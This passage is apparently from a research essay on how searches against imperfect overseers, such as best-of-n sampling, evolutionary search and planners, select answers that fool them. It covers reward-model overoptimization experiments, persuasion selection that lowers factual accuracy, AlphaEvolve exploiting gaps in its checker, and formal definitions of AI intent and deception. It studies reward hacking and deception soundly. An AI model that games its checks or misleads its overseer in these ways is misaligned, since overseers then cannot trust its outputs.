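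Taylor also proved that no rule offers a better worst-case guarantee than hers if all anyone knows about the hidden costs is their average under the base distribution. Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an action, though the score may overrate an action by any amount. If overrating is limited but underrating isn't, either plain imitation of the base distribution or full optimization offers a better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games, where they beat full optimizers on all three but clearly beat plain imitation on only one.

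The guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so it offers little protection if that distribution is already dangerous. A language model trained on the ratings of reviewers who like catch-all handlers may write them in one draft in ten, and a tenfold increase then makes them certain. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, where the increases in probability can multiply. Over ten independent steps with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely.

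### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is sometimes too pessimistic for a search. In the Gaussian case, the score overstates quality but is still worth maximizing. Whether that holds under extreme selection depends largely on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare.

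A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the expected quality of answers that score above a threshold as the threshold rises, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of those answers returns to the average for unselected answers. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, although the search neither improves average quality nor makes it worse.

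In a numerical example, quality again follows a bell curve with variance 1. The overseer overrates every answer by at least 1 point, and by more than x points with probability 1/x³. About one answer in ten then scores 3 or more, and these answers have an average quality of about 1.3. About one in a thousand scores 10 or more, with an average quality of about 0.3, and about one in a million scores 100 or more, with an average of about 0.03. Moderate selection therefore raises average quality, but much stronger selection loses almost all of that gain.

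Suppose a huge error is hardly rarer than a slightly smaller one. An average answer, with a quality of 0, needs an error of 100 points to reach a threshold score of 100. An answer with a quality of 1 needs an error of 99, which is only 3 per cent more likely. Good answers therefore have almost no advantage in reaching the threshold, and most of the answers that reach it are ordinary ones with enormous errors. If the errors are Gaussian, an error of 99 is vastly more likely than one of 100, so nearly everything that reaches the threshold has high quality too.

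The tails also matter when developers train a model to maximize a reward, as in distillation. Developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the new model close to answers on which the reward is reliable. Kwa and colleagues proved that, when the reward's error is heavy-tailed and true quality isn't, some models earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. Such a model nearly always behaves like the original but very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high reward. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a model, and the two reward models they examined seemed to have light tails.

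Kwa and colleagues prove that more selection can raise quality without limit when the overseer's error is light-tailed, but their proof requires the error to be independent of quality. They also give an example where it isn't independent. Quality follows a bell curve with variance 1. The overseer judges very good and very bad answers perfectly, but on mediocre answers, with a quality between −1 and 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, the very highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers, because a large error on a mediocre answer is far more common than an answer good enough to earn the same score. As selection increases, expected quality approaches 1, the top of the mediocre range, because answers there need the smallest error to reach a given score. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but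 they are right that the gain from selection is limited.

Selecting too hard for a high score can be useless or even harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a "benign" form, unrelated to Christiano's benign failures. In this form, the correlation between score and quality fades to zero among the top scorers, but quality keeps rising as selection gets stronger. This happens when errors are Gaussian and vary less than quality does, even if the two are correlated. Among answers that all look excellent, a slightly higher score is then very weak evidence of higher quality.

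In their example of the strong form, large errors are more common on worse answers. As the score threshold rises, expected quality falls towards its minimum. Doubling the threshold cuts expected quality to a quarter with one setting of the error's tail, and to an eighth with a lighter tail. This complicates the conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that the outcome depends mainly on relative tail thickness, because it also depends on which answers the overseer overrates. In the patch example, she overrates the dangerous ones.

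A limited scale doesn't prevent the problem either. Scores out of 100 can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, but a score of 95 was enough for the faulty patch to beat sound patches that scored 90.

### Four kinds of failure, one of which needs an adversary

The mathematics so far doesn't assume that anyone wants the overseer to be wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways in which optimizing a measure can break its link to the goal, and only one of them requires an opponent.

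The Gaussian example shows regressional failure. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for noise, so the winner is predictably worse than its score indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that it is just irreducible error, whereas Goodhart's law suggests that something has unexpectedly gone wrong. The objection has some merit here, since the top-rated answer is still the best choice when the ratings are equally noisy and Gaussian.

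In extremal failure, selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds beyond its design limit. The engineer's trust in error handling can fail in the same way. More error handling usually means a more careful patch, but a handler can catch so much that it disables the permission check. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate than noise because ordinary cases show no sign of it.

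Causal failure requires an intervention but not an opponent. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may find that a large group of windmills changes the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who alters test scores, which raises the measure without improving learning. In the vault, the machinery carries out the plan that the search returns, so the plan can change the measurement itself by tampering with the camera. A search through patches can't change the measurement if the engineer rates each patch before anyone runs it.

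Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. The agent may exploit a measure that it knows the overseer will use, or respond to an incentive she created in a way she did not want. The usual example is a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Other examples are an attacker who submits a patch written to please the engineer and a generator that plans around her beliefs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did not expect this kind of failure in their experiments, because they thought the models of the time were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately. They warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

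An adversary usually works through the other three kinds of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe agents who amplify noise, push the system into extreme cases or interfere with the causes of the measurement. The weakness in the overseer's judgement can therefore be the same whether an attacker exploits it deliberately or a search finds it without intent.

### When selection is harmless

Rating errors, however large, can change which answer is selected only if they put a worse answer above a better one. An engineer who scores every patch 20 points too high still picks the best one. So does an engineer whose errors grow or shrink with quality, as long as a better patch always gets a higher score.

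Overrating a patch also does more harm than underrating one. If the engineer wrongly rejects half of the sound patches among a thousand, hundreds remain, and the best of them is nearly as good as the best of the thousand. But the search will select a flawed patch if she overrates it badly enough, even if it is the only one she misjudges. For a large search, an overseer who is too harsh is therefore much safer than one who is occasionally too generous, even if their average errors are the same size.

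When the overseer's errors are independent and have light enough tails, stronger selection still improves the expected quality of the chosen answer. The answer's score overestimates its quality on average, but a Bayesian adjustment can correct this. If the errors are also small compared with the differences between answers, the overestimate nearly disappears.

If none of these conditions holds, safety depends on fooling answers being rare enough for the size of the search. If each of n drafts has a probability p of being a fooling answer, the chance of returning one is at most n × p. When p is one in 100,000, a hundred drafts carry a risk of at most 0.1 per cent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a single bad answer could do. Judging the risk also requires knowing p, which the overseer can't find by counting fooling answers among ordinary drafts, because the overseer mistakes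 them for the best answers.

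## Experiments with sampling and evolutionary search against imperfect judges

An overseer can't count the answers that fool her, so experimenters count them using a measure of quality that plays no part in the selection. A generator writes a pool of candidates, an imperfect judge picks the winner, and the experimenter checks the winner against the independent measure. The judge is usually a reward model, trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Repeating this with larger pools shows whether quality rises along with the judge's score.

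### Small judges checked against a larger one

Human ratings are expensive, and an experiment with many pool sizes needs many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. The generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 series, trained to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. They then ran best-of-n with the small judges on pools of up to 60,000 answers.

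As the pool grew, the winner's gold score first rose and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. The gold scores follow a simple formula:

R = d × (α − β × d)

R is the winner's average gain in gold score over a single draw, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge. Gao and colleagues found the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it on pools of up to 60,000.

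The gain peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows so slowly with the size of the pool, the gain also declines slowly as candidates are added. If quality peaked at 100 candidates, the formula implies that the winner would still be better than a random draw until the pool reached about 5 million.

Because independent Gaussian errors can't produce such a fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to extremal failure. In their example, longer answers are better throughout a judge's training data, so the judge learns to reward length and continues to reward it even when extra length no longer helps.

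Larger judges and judges with more training data held up better. Judges of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was almost the same. A generator that was trying to fool the judge would probably have got better at it with size, so these results fit an accident of selection better than a strategy, though they cover only two generator sizes.

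The main weakness of the experiment is its measure of truth. The gold model is also a reward model, and the small judges learned from its labels. If the gold model overrates confident bluffing, for example, the small judges will learn to do the same, and the experiment will count the bluffs as good answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The experiment therefore probably understates how often selection would fool a person.

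### Newer versions of the same experiment

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with a different family of models. The generator, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, had been trained on example answers but not on ratings. It wrote 12,600 answers to each prompt. The judges had only 44 million parameters, and the researchers used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the measure of true quality. To imitate disagreement between human raters, they trained some judges on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

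In some runs, quality again rose and then fell. Khalaf and colleagues also point out that if the judge disagrees with the truth throughout, selection can do harm from the start, and it is then best to draw a single sample.

They state a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as the pool grows. That isn't true of every judge. A judge might be right about ordinary answers, wrong about impressive ones and right again about the very best. Suppose an answer's quality depends on its rank u in the judge's scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, as follows:

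quality = 1 + u − 2u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰

The average quality of the best-rated answer then rises up to 2 candidates, falls until about 60, and rises again after that. A company that found a peak in a small trial could not be sure how a much larger search would affect quality.

In a separate test, Khalaf and colleagues planted the error themselves. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the judge agree perfectly with the truth except in the top 5 per cent of its scores, where higher scores meant worse answers. From about 50 candidates upwards, a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-rated answer could do 10 per cent better than always taking the top-rated one. That threshold is about what one would expect, since a pool of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one answer from the top 5 per cent. The test confirms that larger pools are more likely to expose an error in the judge's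 top scores, but it doesn't measure how common such errors are in real judges.

More training data makes a judge safer to search against, but only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and judges with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts that the judges had not seen in training. The researchers varied the number of comparisons in a judge's training data from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any pool size.

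That peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), which increases only from about 2.5 to 3.6 when the data grows 500-fold. For the smallest judge, log M fits almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were randomly reversed.

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth with a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent and Gaussian. They prove that no method of selection can then gain more than

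σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any other answer. Once the search has made full use of what the judge knows, a bigger pool can't help.

For example, if one answer in a hundred suits the prompt, then with 600 comparisons the data becomes the tighter limit at about 34 candidates, and with 300,000 comparisons it does so at about 16,000 candidates. These figures are only illustrative, because real judges also learn general features that carry over to new answers.

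### Problems with a right answer

Some experiments measure true quality by whether the answer to a problem is correct, which doesn't depend on any model's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, to generate answers, and OASST, an open-source reward model, as the main judge. The researchers tried pools of 1 to 512 answers on three sets of problems.

| Problems | Accuracy at the best pool size | Accuracy with 512 candidates |
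|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The judge's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard fell far more steeply than the 2022 formula would predict. With 512 answers to choose from, the judge picked a wrong one more than 98 per cent of the time. It was right about ten times as often at the best pool size.

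The judge ranked a detailed but wrong answer to one arithmetic problem first out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's amount and David's, which is 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer has four numbered steps, but it halves David's laundry instead of Sarah's and arrives at 50. The judge ranked a short, correct answer to another problem 976th.

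The researchers also tried ignoring the judge's score. Using only arithmetic problems, they trained a second model to recognise answers typical of the generator, then picked the most typical answer from each pool. On BIG-Bench Hard this gave 22.1 per cent accuracy with 512 candidates. Adding the judge's score back in cut accuracy to 11.0 per cent. This suggests that the answers that fooled the judge were unusual, as one would expect from extremal failure. But this method also favours answers in the required format, which may explain some of its advantage.

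Other judges gave very different results. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compared four judges, including OASST, on the chat model Phi-3-Mini's answers to three sets of problems. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from a single draw to each judge's pick from 8,192 answers.

| Judge | GSM8K | MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
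| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The MMLU figures are uncertain by 5 or 6 points either way, but the overall pattern is clear. With the same generator and the same amount of search, selection made results worse with a poor judge and improved them a lot with a better one. The largest judge wasn't always the best, so size is only a rough guide to a judge's quality.

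These results count against any claim that a search through thousands of candidates must end in answers that fool the judge. They don't show that the better judges were safe at every pool size, because accuracy may have peaked earlier and already begun to fall. A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results might differ if someone graded whole proofs instead of final answers. A proof is closer to what an overseer usually has to judge.

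Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that average quality may not mean much in many practical settings, and instead measure how often one answer beats another in a direct comparison. They find that best-of-n can still exploit a judge's errors by that measure.

### Selecting for persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most of them discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. These experiments are closer to the case of a person coming to believe something false than experiments with a reward model that misjudges arithmetic.

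The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. In some later conversations, the chat model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the largest predicted shift. The scorer was an explicit model of what people would come to believe, and the search used it only to choose among replies the chat model had already written.

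With two open Llama models, one small and one very large, selection moved people's opinions a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy by having another version of GPT-4o check each claim against the web, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample of messages. Commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 gained much less persuasiveness from selection, 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the scorer less to choose from.

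Most of the evidence is against the explanation that false claims are more persuasive and that the search favored them for that reason. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

Making many claims, true or false, did persuade people. Selection added 1.15 claims to the average conversation, which may account for some of the extra inaccuracy. But across the prompts in the study, each additional claim was associated with only about 0.3 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, and it is unclear what else the scorer was selecting for.

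Fine-tuning the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and hardly changed persuasiveness. Imitation and selection for a predicted effect can therefore change accuracy in opposite directions, even when both start from the same kind of conversation.

The chat models had a reason to mislead, because they were instructed to persuade. But they had the same instructions without selection, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference in accuracy. Selection must have contributed, even though neither the scorer nor the rule that picked the reply was designed to favor false claims.

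Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that selecting for persuasion can also help a judge reach the truth. In their experiment, a judge who had not read a short story chose between two answers to a question about it. Two copies of a language model that had the story argued for opposite answers. Each wrote up to 16 or 32 versions of its argument, and GPT-4-Turbo, which did not have the story, picked the version most likely to convince the judge.

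The judge chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive. When there were 16 versions to choose from, a language-model judge was right 76 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 48 per cent when it had only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent.

The same paper also reports the opposite effect in a set-up that Khan and colleagues call consultancy, where only one model argues and half the time it must defend the wrong answer. Here stronger selection made the language-model judge less accurate. With 16 versions, language-model judges were 54 per cent accurate and people were 78 per cent accurate. Each participant in the political conversations heard one model argue for one side, which is much closer to consultancy than to debate, so the two studies agree more than their titles suggest.

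An opponent matters because selection then strengthens both sides. If there are more good arguments for the true answer than for the false one, a larger search helps the honest side more. The debaters' ratings showed an advantage for the honest side that grew as the debaters became more persuasive. A consultant has no opponent to point out weak arguments. Consultants defending wrong answers also gained more from selection than those defending right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so a search can improve the arguments for incorrect answers more.

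The judge's errors also seem to have differed in kind between debate and consultancy. When Khan and colleagues had the same language-model judge decide several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points in debates but fell slightly in consultancy. Repeating a judgement cancels random errors but not systematic ones, which suggests that the judge had a consistent vulnerability to a lone consultant's arguments.

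Two other features of the design made it harder to mislead the judge. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked the genuine ones, and the judge was less accurate in both set-ups without quotations. The people in the political study had no program marking which claims were genuine. The researchers also limited the length of the arguments so that the search could not win just by making them longer, because they had found that the judge preferred longer arguments even when they were worse.

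Another difference is that Hackenburg and colleagues counted accurate claims, while Khan and colleagues counted correct verdicts. A debate could contain more false claims and still end in the right verdict if the opposing model exposed them. In every debate, one of the two models was told to defend a wrong answer, so the experiment shows how selection affects an advocate and is not an example of search without a deceiver.

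### Evolutionary search against a checking program

In evolutionary search, the judge is often an ordinary program, which cannot be persuaded. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a Gemini language model write programs, scores the results automatically, and builds on those that score well. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), its uses include data-centre scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication.

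*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the search cycle with a geometry problem. A program proposes the centres of some circles. The checker rejects malformed proposals, calculates the radius the centres allow, and returns it as the score. AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrites the program to increase the score. Nothing in the cycle is specific to geometry, so the search will optimize for whatever the checker measures. Mathematicians have to make sure the score reflects the mathematics they care about.

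When it doesn't, the search can go wrong in much the same way as best-of-n. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the checker instead of solving the problem. Some of these loopholes existed because the checker tested a condition only at separate points when it was supposed to hold everywhere.

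Suppose, for example, that a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.1 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.1 at all eleven of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it drops to −0.9. A random function would be unlikely to dip in all the right places, but a search that rewards high scores and penalises only the dips it can see will be drawn towards functions of this kind. Each small change that moves a dip away from a test point raises the score, and the search keeps it.

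AlphaEvolve also exploited the mistakes of a cheap language model when the checker relied on that model's answers. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of checker strongly affects the quality of the results, and that designing one without such loopholes is key to finding anything new.

It is hard to say how much of this search was blind. An evolutionary search that changed programs at random could find the gap between the test points, given enough time. But AlphaEvolve's changes come from Gemini, which can reason about code. If Gemini's instructions describe the checker, or if it can infer from past scores how the checker works, it might identify the gap and write a program to exploit it. "Cheating" would then be close to literally true. The finished program and the record of rising scores look the same in both cases.

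### What a cleaner test would need

None of the experiments fully isolates a search that fools its overseer with no deceiver involved. The generators used by Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues come closest. They were trained to imitate example answers, with no training on ratings, and never received the judge's scores, so they had no way to learn which answers the judge scored highly. They also had no obvious reason to deceive anyone. But both groups used another reward model as the ground truth.

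The experiments with arithmetic and other problems measure truth better, but there is more doubt about their generators. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Phi-3-Mini are chat models, and training on people's ratings may already have taught them to write the long, orderly explanations that the OASST judge rewards.

A cleaner test would combine the strengths of both designs. The generator would be a model trained only to predict ordinary text, and its prompt wouldn't mention a judge. It would write each candidate independently. The tasks would have answers that a program or proof could verify, and the judge would make mistakes that the experimenters hadn't built in.

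The experimenters would also have to keep the whole pool, not just the winners. Best-of-n selection makes a flaw at most n times as common, so one that appears in 10 per cent of the winners from pools of 1,000 must appear in at least one in 10,000 answers before selection. Picking a random answer from each pool would show how often the flaw appears without selection.

To test whether the generator was tailoring its answers to the judge, the experimenters could run it again with a description of the judge in the prompt. If the flaw became more common among the drafts, the generator would be using that description. Selection alone was enough to produce fooling answers if the judge was already picking flawed ones when the prompt didn't describe it. For an evolutionary search, the experimenters could compare a language model given the checker's code, one given only the scores, and a program that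 makes random changes. Loopholes found only by the first model would be hard to attribute to selection alone.

Ideally, the judge would be a person with an AI assistant, since amplification relies on that kind of overseer. But rating 1,000 candidates for each of 100 problems would take 100,000 careful judgements. Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people to avoid this kind of expense.

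## What could count as intent in a search process

Whether a blind search intends to fool the engineer when it returns the faulty patch depends on what counts as intent in a machine, and researchers disagree about this. Some require a goal and a belief inside the machine. Others ask how the machine would behave if its actions had different consequences, or look only at how its outputs affect the people who receive them. Under some of these definitions, even blind best-of-n sampling pursues the engineer's approval, and under others it can deceive her without intending to.

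### A goal and a belief

An ordinary liar wants something and believes that misleading somebody will help to get it. On a strict definition based on this case, a search process has intent if some component has a goal, believes that an output will mislead the overseer, and produces the output for that reason. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) supports the belief requirement, arguing that an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone.

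Some philosophers hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal structure that reflects it, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* instead uses Daniel Dennett's standard, by which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Even this looser standard is hard to apply to language models, because their apparent beliefs change easily with the context and they often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

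Blind best-of-n sampling meets neither standard. The script holds a list of scores and has no representation of the engineer or the permission server. The model that writes the drafts may contain information about both, but it doesn't tailor the drafts to the engineer. Treating the search as an agent that wants to fool her would also predict its behaviour badly, because the script installs a sound patch whenever one scores highest. The rule "install whatever scores highest" always predicts what the script does, without assuming any belief about misleading her.

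In an evolutionary search, the surviving drafts come to reflect the engineer's tastes, but no component uses this information to work out what she will think. An observer might find it convenient to say that the search "knows" her tastes, but could still predict what it will keep from the simple rule that it keeps high-scoring drafts.

A planner with a model of the overseer predicts what she will think, so it has a belief about her on either view. But it might not believe that she will be misled. If the planner and the overseer both mistake the catch-all handler for good practice, the planner isn't lying, just as a salesman who sincerely recommends a faulty car isn't lying.

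### Changing the engineer's blind spot

A definition based on behaviour doesn't require identifying beliefs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example of an agent is a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse heads right, but if the cheese is usually on the left and the mouse has had time to learn this, it heads left. To count as an agent, the mouse must also be choosing a direction because the choice affects where it ends up. If it ended up in the same place either way, moving the cheese should no longer change its choice.

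The same test works on the patch search. Suppose the engineer learns to distrust catch-all handlers but starts giving extra points to patches that store past permission decisions. These patches look efficient, but they let in people whose access the company has since withdrawn. If the company repeats the search, these patches score highest and the script installs one of them. The flaw in the installed patch changes when her blind spot changes, and this can happen only because her scores depend on the patches. If she scored patches without reading them, a change in her taste would not affect the result.

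By this test the whole search is an agent whose goal is a high score from the engineer. Its parts are not agents, because the generator still writes the same kinds of draft in the same proportions and the script still picks the largest number. If the engineer changes her mind after she has finished scoring, the search adapts only if she scores the drafts again.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about thermostats. They don't count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because it would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. In the same way, they count the process that trains a network by reward as an agent, but generally not the finished network. They note that these conclusions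 depend on which variables the investigator includes in the model.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) offers a rival definition that doesn't depend on how the system came about. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. The method is to look for a consistent way to interpret a finished machine's internal states as beliefs about such a problem. The two approaches could disagree about a model that writes catch-all handlers because reviewers rewarded them, since Kenton and colleagues would look at the training as well as the model.

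The company might hope to stop the search from following the engineer's blind spot by replacing her during the run with a model trained on her past ratings. Researchers have proposed something similar for recommender systems, which may push users towards extreme views because predictable users are easier to please. Under the proposal, developers would reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so it would gain nothing from changing the real user.

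Kenton and colleagues found a gap in this argument. If developers build the model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore what the system recommends. The system still adapts to its influence on people, but with a delay. Similarly, a scorer trained on the engineer's ratings would bring her blind spot into the patch search.

The other kinds of search adapt sooner. If the engineer's taste changes halfway through an evolutionary search, later rounds start to select for the new flaw. A planner can switch as soon as its model of her reflects the change, before she has scored any new drafts.

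Following the blind spot is still weak evidence of intent. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with much stronger notions of goal-directedness that require planning and self-awareness. The test also shows only that the search pursues high scores, not whether it pursues the engineer's mistake or merely benefits from it.

### Which effects explain the choice

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, separate what an agent intends from what it merely causes by asking whether the agent would have acted the same way if the action had made no difference to the outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine this test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway,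 he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knows he will.

In its simplest form, an agent that chose action a over an alternative a′ intended an outcome O if

EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would have left it)

EU is the agent's expected utility, a measure of how good it expects the result to be. O must also be the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds, so that side effects such as the burnt car don't count. If the agent acted for several reasons that were each too weak alone, every outcome in that smallest set counts as intended.

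We can apply this to the patch search by treating the installed patch's score as the search's utility. The faulty patch scores 95 and the best sound patch scores 90. If the installed patch were certain to score 95 whichever one the script chose, the sound patch would do just as well, so the search intends the high score. If the service were certain to leak documents with either patch, the faulty one would still score 5 points more, so the leak is a side effect. The engineer's mistake is also a side effect, because if she were wrong about the sound patch too and its score stayed the same, the search would have no reason to switch.

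This result depends on how the investigator describes the situation, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can reach five other people. If the collision and the man's death are separate events in the model, the person intends the collision but not the death, whereas if they are a single event, the person intends the death too. Similarly, an investigator who treats "she approves the faulty patch" as one event, without representing her mistake separately, will conclude that the search intends the mistake.

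Requiring an agent to intend the mistake itself would be too strict. Someone who sells a car with hidden rust wants the buyer to think the car is sound, and would usually be just as happy if it really were. The seller is dishonest because he tries to win the buyer's trust while knowing about the rust.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition of deception that covers the seller. One agent deceives another about a claim if three conditions hold:

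- It intentionally causes the other's decision.
- The other falsely believes the claim.
- It does not believe the claim itself.

They illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise, and its opponent wants to attack only if it is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its strength, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak signaller that defends passes for strong and gets 2 points, while retreating would bring an attack and only 1 point. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, deceiving the opponent about its strength.

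Sahbane and colleagues also define belief by behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. The engineer falsely believes that the faulty patch is secure, since she would have scored it differently if she had seen it leak. The script never observes whether a patch is secure, so it has no belief either way and so doesn't believe the claim. Blind best-of-n sampling therefore meets both conditions, though it meets the second, not believing the claim, only through ignorance.

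Whether the search deceives her therefore depends on whether it intentionally causes her decision. In best-of-n sampling, she scores all thousand drafts before the script picks one. The script's choice can't affect her opinion of any of them, and Ward and colleagues prove that an agent doesn't intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever it did. The script causes the installation of a patch she has already misjudged.

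In an evolutionary search, selection affects the engineer's later judgements because the drafts the script keeps determine what she sees next. But the script keeps them for the scores they already have, and it would keep the same ten drafts even if every variation of them were certain to fail in the next round. A planner, by contrast, chooses what to show her because of what it expects her to think, so it intentionally causes her decision, and it deceives her unless it believes the patch is sound.

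These verdicts treat the search's scores as its preferences. The main definitions in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and in Ward and colleagues assume that the agent has its own preferences and its own model of cause and effect. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition that depends only on whether a system changes its behaviour when someone guarantees an outcome. They acknowledge that this definition can attribute intent to a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational utility maximiser.

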